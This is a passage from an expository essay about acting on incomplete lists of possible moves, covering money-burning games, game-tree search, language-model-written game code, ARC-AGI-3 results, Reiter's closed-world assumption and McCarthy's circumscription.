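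An analyst who left the agent and the bond out of the original game would have predicted that player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. The analysis would have been correct for the moves it listed. People who make threats and promises have a reason to look for moves that the other side's analysis omits, so somebody may be trying to find the omitted move.

### Burning money

A new move can also change the prediction when the player who has it chooses not to use it. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) works through a version of the "battle of the sexes", in which a woman who prefers Bach and a man who prefers Stravinsky want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0.

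They choose at the same time. If both choose Bach, or both choose Stravinsky, their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. (There is also an equilibrium in which they choose at random.) Nothing in the game favours one concert over the other.

Now suppose that she can burn a dollar in front of him before they choose, which lowers her payoff by 1. She has four strategies, and so does he, because his choice can depend on whether she burns the dollar. Each column heading gives the concert he chooses if she keeps the dollar, then the one he chooses if she burns it. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

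| | Bach / Bach | Bach / Stravinsky | Stravinsky / Bach | Stravinsky / Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, Bach | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Burn, Bach | 2, 1 | –1, 0 | 2, 1 | –1, 0 |
| Burn, Stravinsky | –1, 0 | 0, 3 | –1, 0 | 0, 3 |

A strategy is *weakly dominated* if another is at least as good against every strategy the other player might use and better against at least one. The argument deletes such strategies one after another.

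1. Delete "burn, Stravinsky". It never gives her more than 0, while "keep, Bach" gives her 0 or 3.
2. If he sees her burn the dollar, he can now conclude that she will choose Bach. Delete his two strategies that respond to a burnt dollar with Stravinsky.
3. "Burn, Bach" now gives her 2 for certain, and "keep, Stravinsky" gives her at most 1. Delete "keep, Stravinsky".
4. If he sees her keep the dollar, he can now conclude that she will choose Bach in that case too. Delete his remaining strategy that responds with Stravinsky.
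5. He will choose Bach whatever she does with the dollar, so she gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by burning it. Delete "burn, Bach".

She keeps the dollar and they both go to hear Bach. The prediction is now her favourite outcome, although she burns nothing. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) proved a general version of this result for games in which one player has a single favourite outcome, the other player's action in that outcome is his only best reply to hers, and she can burn any multiple of a small enough sum. In *On forward induction in money-burning games*, Shimoji (2002) showed that a different solution method, extensive-form rationalizability, gives the same unique outcome for these games.

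The result depends heavily on who has the extra move. Ben-Porath and Dekel found that if both players can burn money, one after the other, before a battle of the sexes, the player with the last chance to burn has the advantage. They also studied a game in which the players agree about the best outcome, with 9 each if both cooperate and 6 each if neither does. If both can burn 1.5 at the same time before playing it, deleting dominated strategies no longer rules out that both burn the money and then fail to cooperate, which leaves them with 4.5 each. The result also depends on which sums the players can burn. In another game, where they can coordinate on 90 each or 72 each, the option to burn a single fixed sum never determines which outcome they reach, whatever the sum, but the option to burn any of a range of sums does.

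Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested a burning-money game on people in 2005. Players who could burn money had no advantage when the game appeared as a table. These players had some advantage when it appeared as a sequence of moves, but the results didn't fit the reasoning above.

Osborne and Rubinstein don't think the argument reveals much about concerts. A man who sees a woman burn a dollar may conclude that she is irrational. They argue that no reasonable person would think the dollar relevant to the choice of concert, so a good model would leave the move out, even if a referee had explained it to both players. They admit that it is far from clear what principle makes the move irrelevant.

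Their objection is reasonable, but it changes what a complete list of moves has to contain. Anyone with a dollar can burn it, so a list of everything the players can physically do includes that move. If the list should contain only the moves that the players consider relevant, the modeller needs to know how they see the situation and can't learn that from the rules of the game.

### The case for closed models

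The most modest defence of closed models is that they are idealisations. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger compare a game with complete rules to a perfect vacuum in physics. Neither is realistic, but both let people study one thing without interference, which in game theory is the effect of individual decisions. This is a good reason to study such games, but it doesn't show that their predictions are roughly right when the rules are nearly complete. Although a little air barely affects how a stone falls, adding one move to a game can reverse the prediction, even if no player uses that move.

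A second defence is that game theorists can always write a larger game. If someone points out a missing action, the modeller can add it, and the result is again a game with complete rules. This is true. Adding the dollar turned a game with two strategies for each player into one with four, and the same theory applied to both. But the modeller also has to specify available actions, information sets and payoffs for the new histories, and then solve the game again, since the old solution may no longer hold. It also doesn't follow that the theory covers every action, because it covers only those that someone has pointed out. If there is a further action that nobody has mentioned, the larger game has the same gap as the smaller one.

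The economist John Harsanyi found a way to deal with players who aren't sure what the others can do. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers an army that doesn't know how many firearms the enemy has. We can describe this as doubt about which strategies the enemy has, if a strategy means firing a certain number of weapons. We can also describe it as doubt about results, if a strategy means firing a certain percentage of them. Harsanyi showed that doubts about available strategies can always be turned into doubts about payoffs. His argument has three steps:

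1. For the purposes of the theory, a strategy that a player doesn't have is equivalent to one that the player would never use.
2. A player will never use a strategy that brings an extremely bad payoff whatever the others do.
3. So we can put the strategy on the list and give it such a payoff in the cases where the player doesn't have it. Anyone unsure whether the player has it is then unsure about a payoff, and can assign probabilities.

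The method works well in the table with the new column. Suppose the row player thinks there is a probability p that the opponent can choose Right. In the remaining cases, we pretend that the opponent can choose Right but would get a very low payoff from it. Against an opponent who picks the most harmful column he is willing to use, Top gives an expected payoff of 2(1 – p) and Bottom gives 1. The row player should choose Top if p is less than a half and Bottom if it is more. However, the row player can only work this out if he knows that the third column might exist and what its entries would be.

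Harsanyi's definitions contain the same requirement. He takes player i's strategy set to be

Sᵢ = Sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ ∪ Sᵢ⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

where Sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ contains the strategies that player i really has, and each other set Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ contains those that player j thinks player i might conceivably have. He then assumes that every player knows the whole of Sᵢ, and holds that this loses no generality, because any doubt about the set can become a doubt about payoffs. That is correct for a strategy that a player has considered and is unsure about. But the union can also include strategies that have never occurred to some of the players, and the assumption puts these into their heads. Someone who has never thought of a strategy has no doubt about its payoff to begin with, which is why later theorists developed separate models for unaware players.

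This can happen even in chess. Osborne and Rubinstein note that real players may differ in their knowledge of the legal moves, although the theory assumes that everyone knows the rules perfectly. Many beginners have never heard of capturing *en passant*, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. The move is missing from such a beginner's model of the game, which is different from judging it unlikely or terrible for the opponent. The opponent can fix this by showing the beginner the move in the rule book.

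## Predicting consequences when the moves are listed

A beginner who has read all the rules of chess can list the legal moves in any position and work out where each one leads. Someone with a new video game and no manual can see which buttons the controller has, but must press them to learn what they do. Someone who wants to cross a river has neither a list of possible actions nor rules that give their effects. When someone supplies the list of moves, computer programs predict very well if they also have the rules, and they can now often manage without them.

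### Searching a game tree

When the rules are known, a program finds the set A(s) of moves available in the current position s, uses the transition function γ to get the position after each move, and repeats both steps for the opponent's replies. In the following game of noughts and crosses, it is X's turn and the numbers mark the empty squares.

| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | X |
| O | X | 9 |

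X has three legal moves, and O has two replies to each. If O's reply doesn't end the game, X has to take the last square. The whole tree therefore has six branches.

| X plays | O replies | What follows | Result for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | X takes 4 and the board is full | draw |
| 3 | 4 | X takes 9 and completes the right column | win |
| 4 | 3 | O has completed a diagonal | loss |
| 4 | 9 | X takes 3 and the board is full | draw |
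| 9 | 3 | O has completed a diagonal | loss |
| 9 | 4 | X takes 3 and completes the right column | win |

The standard method, *minimax*, assumes that O will choose whichever reply is worst for X. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as –1, the value V(s) of a position is

- the result, if the game is over;
- max over a in A(s) of V(γ(s, a)), if it is X's turn;
- min over a in A(s) of V(γ(s, a)), if it is O's turn.

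Square 3 has the value 0, and squares 4 and 9 have the value –1. Minimax selects square 3 and predicts that O will block at 9, which leads to a draw.

The table contains everything that can happen in this game, so an unlisted move can't make the prediction wrong, but a mistaken view of the opponent can. If O picks replies at random, X wins half the time after playing 3. Square 3 is still the best move, but X can no longer safely predict a draw.

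The other source of error is limited computing time. A *ply* is one move by one player, and from the starting position in chess there are 400 possible sequences of two plies, 197,281 of four and about 119 million of six. Programs therefore stop early and estimate how good a position is. Suppose a program for X looks only one ply ahead and gives a higher score to positions where X has two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Squares 3 and 9 each create one such line, so the program rates them equally, although 9 lets O win on the next move.

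*Monte Carlo tree search* uses limited time more cleverly. The program runs through the game many times, and at each position it has seen before it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far for the player whose turn it is, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the program has rarely tried. In the simplest version, the program estimates a new position by playing random moves to the end. Random play gives square 3 an average of 0.5, square 9 an average of 0 and square 4 an average of –0.5. As the search continues and O's better replies get more visits, these averages fall towards the minimax values.

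Dice and hidden cards make the result uncertain but don't add anything to the list. A poker player doesn't know which hand an opponent holds, but can write down every possible hand.

### Rules as logic

The same search program can play any game if something supplies A(s) and γ. In 2005 computer scientists at Stanford University introduced the *Game Description Language* for a competition in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before they have to play it. The rules are statements in logic, built around a few reserved words. In a slightly simplified notation, a description of noughts and crosses includes these:

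legal(P, mark(N)) if true(cell(N, blank)) and true(control(P))
next(cell(N, x)) if does(xplayer, mark(N))
next(cell(N, M)) if true(cell(N, M)) and M is not blank

The first rule lets player P mark square N if the square is blank and it is P's turn. The second puts an X in the square that player X marks. The third keeps old marks on the board. Without it, earlier marks would vanish after every move, because a fact holds in the next state only if some rule makes it hold. In the planning models described earlier, a fact stays the same unless an action changes it.

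To find A(s), a program takes the facts of the current state and derives every statement that begins with "legal". For the board above, it derives that X may mark squares 3, 4 and 9, and any move it can't derive is illegal. Other rules determine when the game ends and what each player scores. A playable description must give every player at least one legal move until the game ends, so a player waiting for a turn has one legal move, "do nothing".

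### Rules that language models write as code

People have to write these logical rules by hand. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model writes the rules as a Python program instead. The language model received a description of the game in ordinary language and records of a few games played with random moves, including the legal moves at each step. It wrote functions for the legal moves, the next state, the players' observations and the rewards. Each recorded step was then used to test whether the program produced the same results. When a test failed, the language model received the error and revised the program, until every test passed or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves.

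The method did at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. Gemini chose its moves directly, without using a program to search. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) made a similar comparison in *Connect Four* and found that search with a program won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written the program.

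Some of the ten games have hidden cards, and a player may never learn what they were. For these games, Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second program, which generates a possible history of the game from one player's observations. They tested each history by replaying it and checking that it produced the same observations.

In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a language model plays Atari games with the help of a synthesised program. For each available action, the program predicts what will happen over the next few steps. The language model sees these predictions in a table and then picks an action itself.

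When a language model writes a game program from a description and examples, the list of moves may again be incomplete. The program can run without errors and still have the wrong rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that search can start as soon as the code runs, but that strong play depends on the code describing the game correctly. Tests on recorded games catch only some mistakes. If the model leaves *en passant* out of a chess program and no recorded position allows the move, the program will pass every test and the search will never consider *en passant*.

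### Learning the effects from play

In 2020 researchers at DeepMind published MuZero, a program that learned chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games without receiving their rules. It uses three functions, all of them neural networks that it trains by playing:

- one turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state;
- one takes a hidden state and an action, and gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward;
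- one takes a hidden state, and gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the future score.

A tree search then uses the second function in place of γ. Training requires only that the hidden state lead to good predictions of rewards, moves and results, so it doesn't have to record where the pieces stand, much as a predictive state representation can omit a machine's colour. MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and did slightly better at Go.

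MuZero still received a fixed list of possible actions. In the board games, it also received the legal moves in the actual position, at the root of its search tree. It did not receive the legal moves for positions further down the tree, so its search could consider illegal moves there. It soon learned to give them very low probabilities, because they never occurred in the games it trained on.

### Games without instructions

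MuZero needed an enormous number of practice games. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how efficiently a player can work out an unfamiliar game on first contact. The games use a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game draws its controls from the same set: five keys, an undo action and the selection of a cell. Since there are 4,096 cells to select, a player never has more than 4,102 actions. According to ARC Prize's documentation, a program can request the list of available actions, which may change after each step. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what the goal is.

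The list of moves lets a player keep track of what they don't know. The transition function has one entry for each pair of state and action, so the player knows they are missing entries for any key they haven't pressed. If pressing one of these keys moves a block to the left, the player has filled in one entry and can guess a rule for others, such as that the key always moves the block left unless there is a wall in the way. The player can test this guess with the next press.

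The games' designers know the rules, so they can treat the same games as trees to search. They mapped the states a player could reach and estimated how often random moves would win. They wanted random play to beat each level, except the easy opening ones, at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, which doesn't imply that most people could solve them all. The score for a level is roughly (h/a)², where a is the number of actions taken and h is the number that a slightly better than average successful player took. A system that takes 100 actions when h is 10 scores 1%, and matching h on every level would give a score of 100%.

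At launch, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent scores, from December.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
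| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the September result to the *harness*, the software around a model. The harness does make a large difference, but it doesn't contain the rules of the games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, including rules it couldn't use if it forgot them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model from retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations.

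The successful systems often record the game's unstated rules as they play. GPT-6 Astra wrote down what the actions did as logical rules in its own shorthand. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, tries a few actions at a time to test a guess, then saves the confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. Another approach stores the complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. Faisal reports that this approach won a prize for Alexis Fox and co-authors.

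It is less clear why the scores started so low. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% at launch, cleared every level. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the problem, although the text versions lost some of the spatial logic and came from the easier public games. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that the grid was not the obstacle, citing a harness designed by researchers that raised one model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% with the same grid. The harness left the model at 0% on another game. Its hand-built strategy could also have made the grid easier to interpret, so the two results are compatible.

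### Choosing from a complete list

A player who has the full list of actions can still choose badly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) examines this in 17 fast AI systems, most of which produce no text and only return a probability for each option, and in GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. Each test presented a goal, the actions and observations so far, and every admissible next action, of which there were 31 in one household simulation. The researchers also asked separate factual questions about the same situation, such as what the agent was holding and whether its last action had worked.

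The best fast system chose an acceptable action in 81% of 19,663 situations, and GPT-6.1 did so in 88%. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong choices came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

Because the questions might have missed a fact that mattered, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. A model called JEV chose correctly every time when given only a list of those facts, but only 79% of the time when given the full record of events, even though it could answer questions about that record almost perfectly. Code that applied the decision rules to JEV's answers chose correctly 99.6% of the time. In the household simulation, where no short list of rules determines the right action, giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points,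 while giving it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.

The researchers searched ahead in three simulators and found that between 5% and 42% of the choices marked wrong were also optimal, depending on the system and the simulator. In one text game, 96% of the choices marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly were optimal. The 85% figure for GPT-6.1 therefore overstates how often it understood a situation and then acted badly.

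Li and colleagues took the lists of actions from the simulators, databases and existing datasets. They never had a language model propose candidates, because the test would then have measured the proposer as well as the chooser. Suppose a proposer includes an acceptable action 70% of the time, and a chooser picks it in 80% of those cases. Together they succeed 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, and you can't tell from that figure alone which of them needs improving. Supplying the whole list raises the proposer's 70% to 100%, so the test measures only choosing. But the result doesn't show how well a system would do if it had to think of the actions itself.

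*S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the legal actions at each step of a game into a multiple-choice question. This worked for 97 of 102 game environments. The other five either needed actions typed as free text or didn't run on the researchers' software. On one set of games, the three best models made between 22% and 33% of the possible progress, and no other model exceeded 9.7% without extra reasoning time.

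### Without a list

In chess, more computing time helps a program because the best move is always in the game tree. On the riverbank, the program has no list of available actions, A(s), to search. More time would help it compare options someone suggests but, as with Savage's omelette, wouldn't add a new one.

Experiments fill the gap less reliably than they do in ARC-AGI-3. A walker who expects knee-deep water and finds it waist-deep learns that the model was wrong about wading. If the water is knee-deep, the walker gets across wet, as predicted, and never learns that a nearby farmer would have lent a boat. The prediction was correct, but the plan was worse than it needed to be because the walker had no list of untried actions that included asking the farmer.

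Testing whether the list is complete is also hard. Lehrach and colleagues could check a program's legal moves because their records of the real game included the legal moves at every step. Nobody has a record of everything a person could have done at the river. A hundred reports of earlier crossings would help, but they would contain only what those travellers thought of and chose to do. To use a tree search there, a planner has to write a list from such reports and treat it as complete.

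## The closed-world assumption: treating what is not listed as absent

A traveller who can't find a direct flight from Vancouver to New York in Air Canada's timetable concludes that there isn't one. The timetable lists only the flights that the airline runs, so to reach this conclusion the traveller has to assume that an unlisted flight doesn't exist.

The example comes from Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). He had already given the traveller's habit a name and an exact definition in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). A positive fact states that some named things have a property or stand in a relation, such as that flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any positive fact that we can't derive from the database counts as false. In effect, we add to the database DB the statement

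¬P(c) for every positive fact P(c) that DB does not imply

and answer questions from the enlarged database. A fact can be derivable without having its own entry. If the database contains the rule that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals, it implies that each particular flight on that route does.

In one of Reiter's examples there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who doesn't teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. On the *open-world* reading, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown, so the database doesn't identify anyone. To get c and d on that reading, someone would have to enter negative facts as well. There are eight here, against four positive ones, and the imbalance grows quickly as databases get larger. An airline that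 flies 300 routes among 100 cities, counting each direction separately, would need 9,600 entries for the routes it doesn't fly.

Treating what is not listed as absent depends on knowing everything about the subject. An AI textbook calls the closed-world assumption the *Complete Knowledge Assumption*. If a clerk leaves the route from Vancouver to Chicago off a list of Air Canada's routes because nobody has found out whether the airline flies it, travellers will conclude that it doesn't.

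Partial knowledge can even produce a contradiction. Suppose we know that the hidden switch in the drinks machine is set to tea or coffee, but not which. We can't derive that it is set to tea, so we conclude that it isn't, and we conclude the same about coffee. Together, these conclusions contradict what we know. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of *Horn* statements, which never assert that one of several positive facts is true without saying which.

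### Related assumptions

Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separates the closed-world assumption from two others that usually accompany it. Suppose a timetable lists only flights 103 and 203, both from Toronto to Vancouver.

| Assumption | What it adds | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain closure | The listed flights are all the flights there are | An unlisted charter flight |
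| Unique names | Flights 103 and 203 are different flights | One flight sold under two numbers |
| Closed world | A listed flight serves only the routes that the timetable implies | Flight 203 going on to Toulouse |

A traveller needs domain closure and unique names to conclude that exactly two flights connect Toronto and Vancouver. Concluding that no flight goes to Toulouse requires domain closure as well as the closed-world assumption, because that assumption alone covers only flights that have names. The axioms for games described earlier state such closures explicitly.

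### Conclusions that new facts can undo

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set containing them, because the old proof still works. Closed-world reasoning is *non-monotonic* because adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. If Air Canada adds a direct flight from Vancouver to New York, the traveller has to give up the conclusion that there is none, although every old entry is still in the timetable.

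Withdrawing a conclusion can take a lot of work when other conclusions depend on it. Reiter describes a travel consultant who plans a whole trip assuming, for lack of other information, that the client will start from Palo Alto. When the client turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, the consultant has to redo the first leg and possibly the last, but can keep the rest. To know which parts to redo, the consultant needs a record of the assumptions behind each part.

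### Missionaries and cannibals

John McCarthy used a river-crossing puzzle to show how much people assume when they turn a description into a model. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowing boat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The task is to get all six across.

McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), takes his model of the puzzle from the computer scientist Saul Amarel. A state consists of three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The initial state is 331 and the goal is 000. An action is a boatload of x missionaries and y cannibals, and there are five possible loads, since the boat needs a rower and holds at most two people. The transition function is

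γ((m, c, 1), (x, y)) = (m – x, c – y, 0)
γ((m, c, 0), (x, y)) = (m + x, c + y, 1)

A state is safe if m is 0, m is 3, or m equals c. Of the 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, 20 are safe. The following eleven crossings solve the puzzle.

| Crossing | In the boat | Direction | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one missionary, one cannibal | over | 220 |
| 2 | one missionary | back | 321 |
| 3 | two cannibals | over | 300 |
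| 4 | one cannibal | back | 311 |
| 5 | two missionaries | over | 110 |
| 6 | one missionary, one cannibal | back | 221 |
| 7 | two missionaries | over | 020 |
| 8 | one cannibal | back | 031 |
| 9 | two cannibals | over | 010 |
| 10 | one cannibal | back | 021 |
| 11 | two cannibals | over | 000 |

People often get stuck at the sixth crossing, which takes two people back to the bank they want to leave. The only other safe move is to undo the fifth crossing. A program that searches the tree of states finds the solution easily.

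McCarthy was more interested in how people get from the text of the puzzle to this model. He imagines a listener who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but the listener points out that it doesn't exclude one. The person who set the puzzle then rules out bridges, and the listener proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When told the solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. After the setter rules out those problems, the listener suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

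Crossing by bridge and crossing by helicopter are actions missing from A(s). The leak, the missing oars and the monster are objections to γ, because each could prevent a listed action from having its listed result.

McCarthy calls this listener a dunce, though an inventive one, but admits that he is right about the logic. The three-number model doesn't follow from the text, for two reasons. First, the text omits a great deal of common knowledge, such as that rowing across a river doesn't change how many missionaries there are. Second, even if we added that knowledge as further statements, nothing would imply that there is no bridge. The sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" is consistent with everything in the puzzle, and if it is true, the model is wrong.

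The setter of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle could add that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, since people solve the puzzle without being told these things. He also suspected that the only wording without loopholes might be the three-number model stated in English. In a 1972 draft, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, he had written that the mathematical formulation "is not the problem but the solution".

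### Circumscription

McCarthy's proposal was *circumscription*, a rule for conjecturing that the things we can show to have a certain property are the only things that have it. Let A(P) be a statement of the facts about a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same statement with another property Φ in place of P. The circumscription of P is

[A(Φ) and every Φ is a P] implies that every P is a Φ

for any Φ we can define. If a narrower property would fit the facts equally well, the rule concludes that P is no wider than that property.

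Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. Φ fits the facts, and everything that has it is a block, so circumscription lets us conclude that every block is A, B or C. If we then learn that D is also a block, Φ no longer fits and we can't draw that conclusion. If we know only that A or B is a block, circumscription lets us conclude that either A is the only block or B is, whereas Reiter's rule would produce a contradiction.

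Nothing in the river puzzle requires a bridge or a helicopter to exist, so circumscription lets us conjecture that there are none. But nothing requires oars to exist either, and the boat is useless without them. McCarthy's answer was to circumscribe obstacles instead of equipment. It is common knowledge that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. If the facts don't imply any obstacle, we conjecture that there is none and conclude that the boat works. This requires treating "something that prevents the use of the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist, which McCarthy accepted might be philosophically awkward.

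The conjecture therefore depends on which properties we choose to minimise. If we assume there are no bridges or oars, nobody can cross. If we assume there are no bridges or obstacles, we get the puzzle's official model. McCarthy compared the choice of properties for stating the facts with the choice of a coordinate system in physics. Circumscription doesn't determine which properties to minimise, and choosing well requires some prior understanding of rivers and boats.

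### Puzzles, riverbanks and probabilities

By convention, a puzzle contains only what its text and common knowledge imply. McCarthy therefore regards circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in real life. If six real travellers asked how to cross a river, a sensible adviser would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and might first ask whether there is one. A program could likewise plan from a circumscribed model, then either carry out the plan at once or look for facts that would change it.

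Some people had suggested giving the bridge a low probability instead. McCarthy replied that the whole situation, with its peculiar cannibals, can't be regarded as having a probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge in it. This argument works for the puzzle but not for a real river, where the travellers can ask how often rivers in the area have bridges. His more important reply was that people think of the normal case, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider the other possibilities. They usually don't list a bridge among the possibilities, so they have nothing to assign its probability to.

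This reply is convincing about where the list comes from, but probabilities become useful once somebody mentions the bridge. The closed-world conclusion no longer helps at that point, whereas an estimated one-in-three chance that there is a bridge might justify a walk upstream.

### What stays the same, what goes wrong and what else changes

Closure also affects how actions are described. Researchers who tried to write down the effects of actions in logic ran into three problems, and closure helps much more with some of them than with others.

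The *frame problem* is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Suppose the model contains only the rules that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position. We can then derive that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because under these rules, moving it could have changed its colour. We could add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties we would need nearly 100,000 such rules.

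The default in the dock robot's planner solves this problem by keeping each fact as it was unless we can derive that it changed. Reiter called this the dual of the closed-world assumption, under which we treat a statement as false when we can't prove it.

Researchers took years to correctly formalize the rule that things stay as they are by default. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described someone who loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. We expect the victim to die. But if we only minimize unexplained changes, the gun could also somehow become unloaded during the wait and the victim survive, because each history has one exception to the rule. Researchers have since found several solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

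The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, that the default that most things stay the same is plausible only for some properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Few modellers would include fridgeons, but the example shows that the default, like circumscription, depends on a sensible choice of what to list.

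The *qualification problem* is how to state everything that could prevent an action from working. A rowing boat needs oars and rowlocks, which have to be unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add to the list. Closure lets a planner assume that there are no obstacles beyond those listed. This makes planning possible, but it hides the problem instead of solving it, because the plan for crossing the river doesn't show whether somebody has inspected the boat or nobody has thought of leaks.

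The *ramification problem* is how to account for an action's indirect effects. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup comes with it. A program that updates only the direct effects will record that the cup has moved and the spoon is still in the cupboard. The prediction is false because the default that solved the frame problem treats any change missing from the model as one that didn't happen.

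A rule that contents move with their container would correct the prediction about the spoon, but such rules don't always determine what happens. The computer scientist Fangzhen Lin gave the example of a suitcase that opens when both catches are up. Suppose one catch is up and someone lifts the other. The suitcase could open, or the first catch could drop, and both results satisfy the rule that the suitcase is never shut with both catches up. Lin therefore added statements about what causes what. In an online discussion of this approach, Peter Grünwald objected that it wasn't clear what has to happen in the real world for something to count as "caused".

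None of the three problems arises for a chess program, because the rules specify when a move is legal and everything it changes. Outside games, a planner can usually assume that things stay the same, since most actions leave most things unchanged. But whether a boat is sound or a cup is empty varies from case to case, so the planner may have to check.

### Closed worlds in the ultimatum game

People seem to reason this way too. In one experiment, people read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have one. About 90% concluded that she will study late. When people also read that she will study late if the library is open, only about 60% did. The extra sentence doesn't contradict the others, but it makes readers think of an obstacle they had assumed was absent. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explained such results as closed-world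 reasoning.

Xue (2013), in *Towards Closed-World Reasoning in Games*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, applied their method to the *ultimatum game*, the sharing game described earlier with a sum of money in place of the two objects. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, because rejecting it leaves both players with nothing. In Western countries, however, people often reject offers below 30% of the sum.

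Xue's responder starts from two rules:

accept if the offer is above zero and the proposer isn't antisocial
the proposer is antisocial if the offer is unfair and nothing excuses it

Responders treat these rules as the only ones that lead to each conclusion, so they read "if" as "if and only if". They also assume there is no unfairness or excuse until they notice one.

| What the responder takes into account | Is the proposer antisocial? | Reply |
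|---|---|---|
| a fair offer | no | accept |
| an unfair offer | yes | reject |
| an unfair offer, but the unfairness seems irrelevant | no | accept |
| an unfair offer and an excuse, such as poverty | no | accept |

Xue tested the idea on 46 students at Brooklyn College. They imagined that a classmate had offered them three of ten percentage points of bonus credit and would keep the other seven. Thirty-four accepted the offer and twelve rejected it. When asked to explain their choices, one student who rejected the offer wrote that she would accept if the classmate had his reasons, which fits the rule about excuses. Students who stressed unfairness tended to reject, and those who mentioned the importance of grades tended to accept.

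Xue then told the students that the classmate had been born with a heart disease. In a pilot at Tilburg University with only five usable responses, students had mentioned illness as a reason to accept an unfair offer. Most of the Brooklyn students had also ranked heart disease as more unfair than a 7–3 split in a survey just before the game. Even so, only one of the 46 changed their answer, and 91% volunteered that the disease was irrelevant. Xue took this as evidence that people consider only some facts when making a decision, even when they have just thought about others. However, the prediction that illness would be one of the facts they considered was wrong. The 34 students who had already accepted the offer had little reason to change their answer, so the test of whether illness would excuse an unfair offer depended on the other 12.

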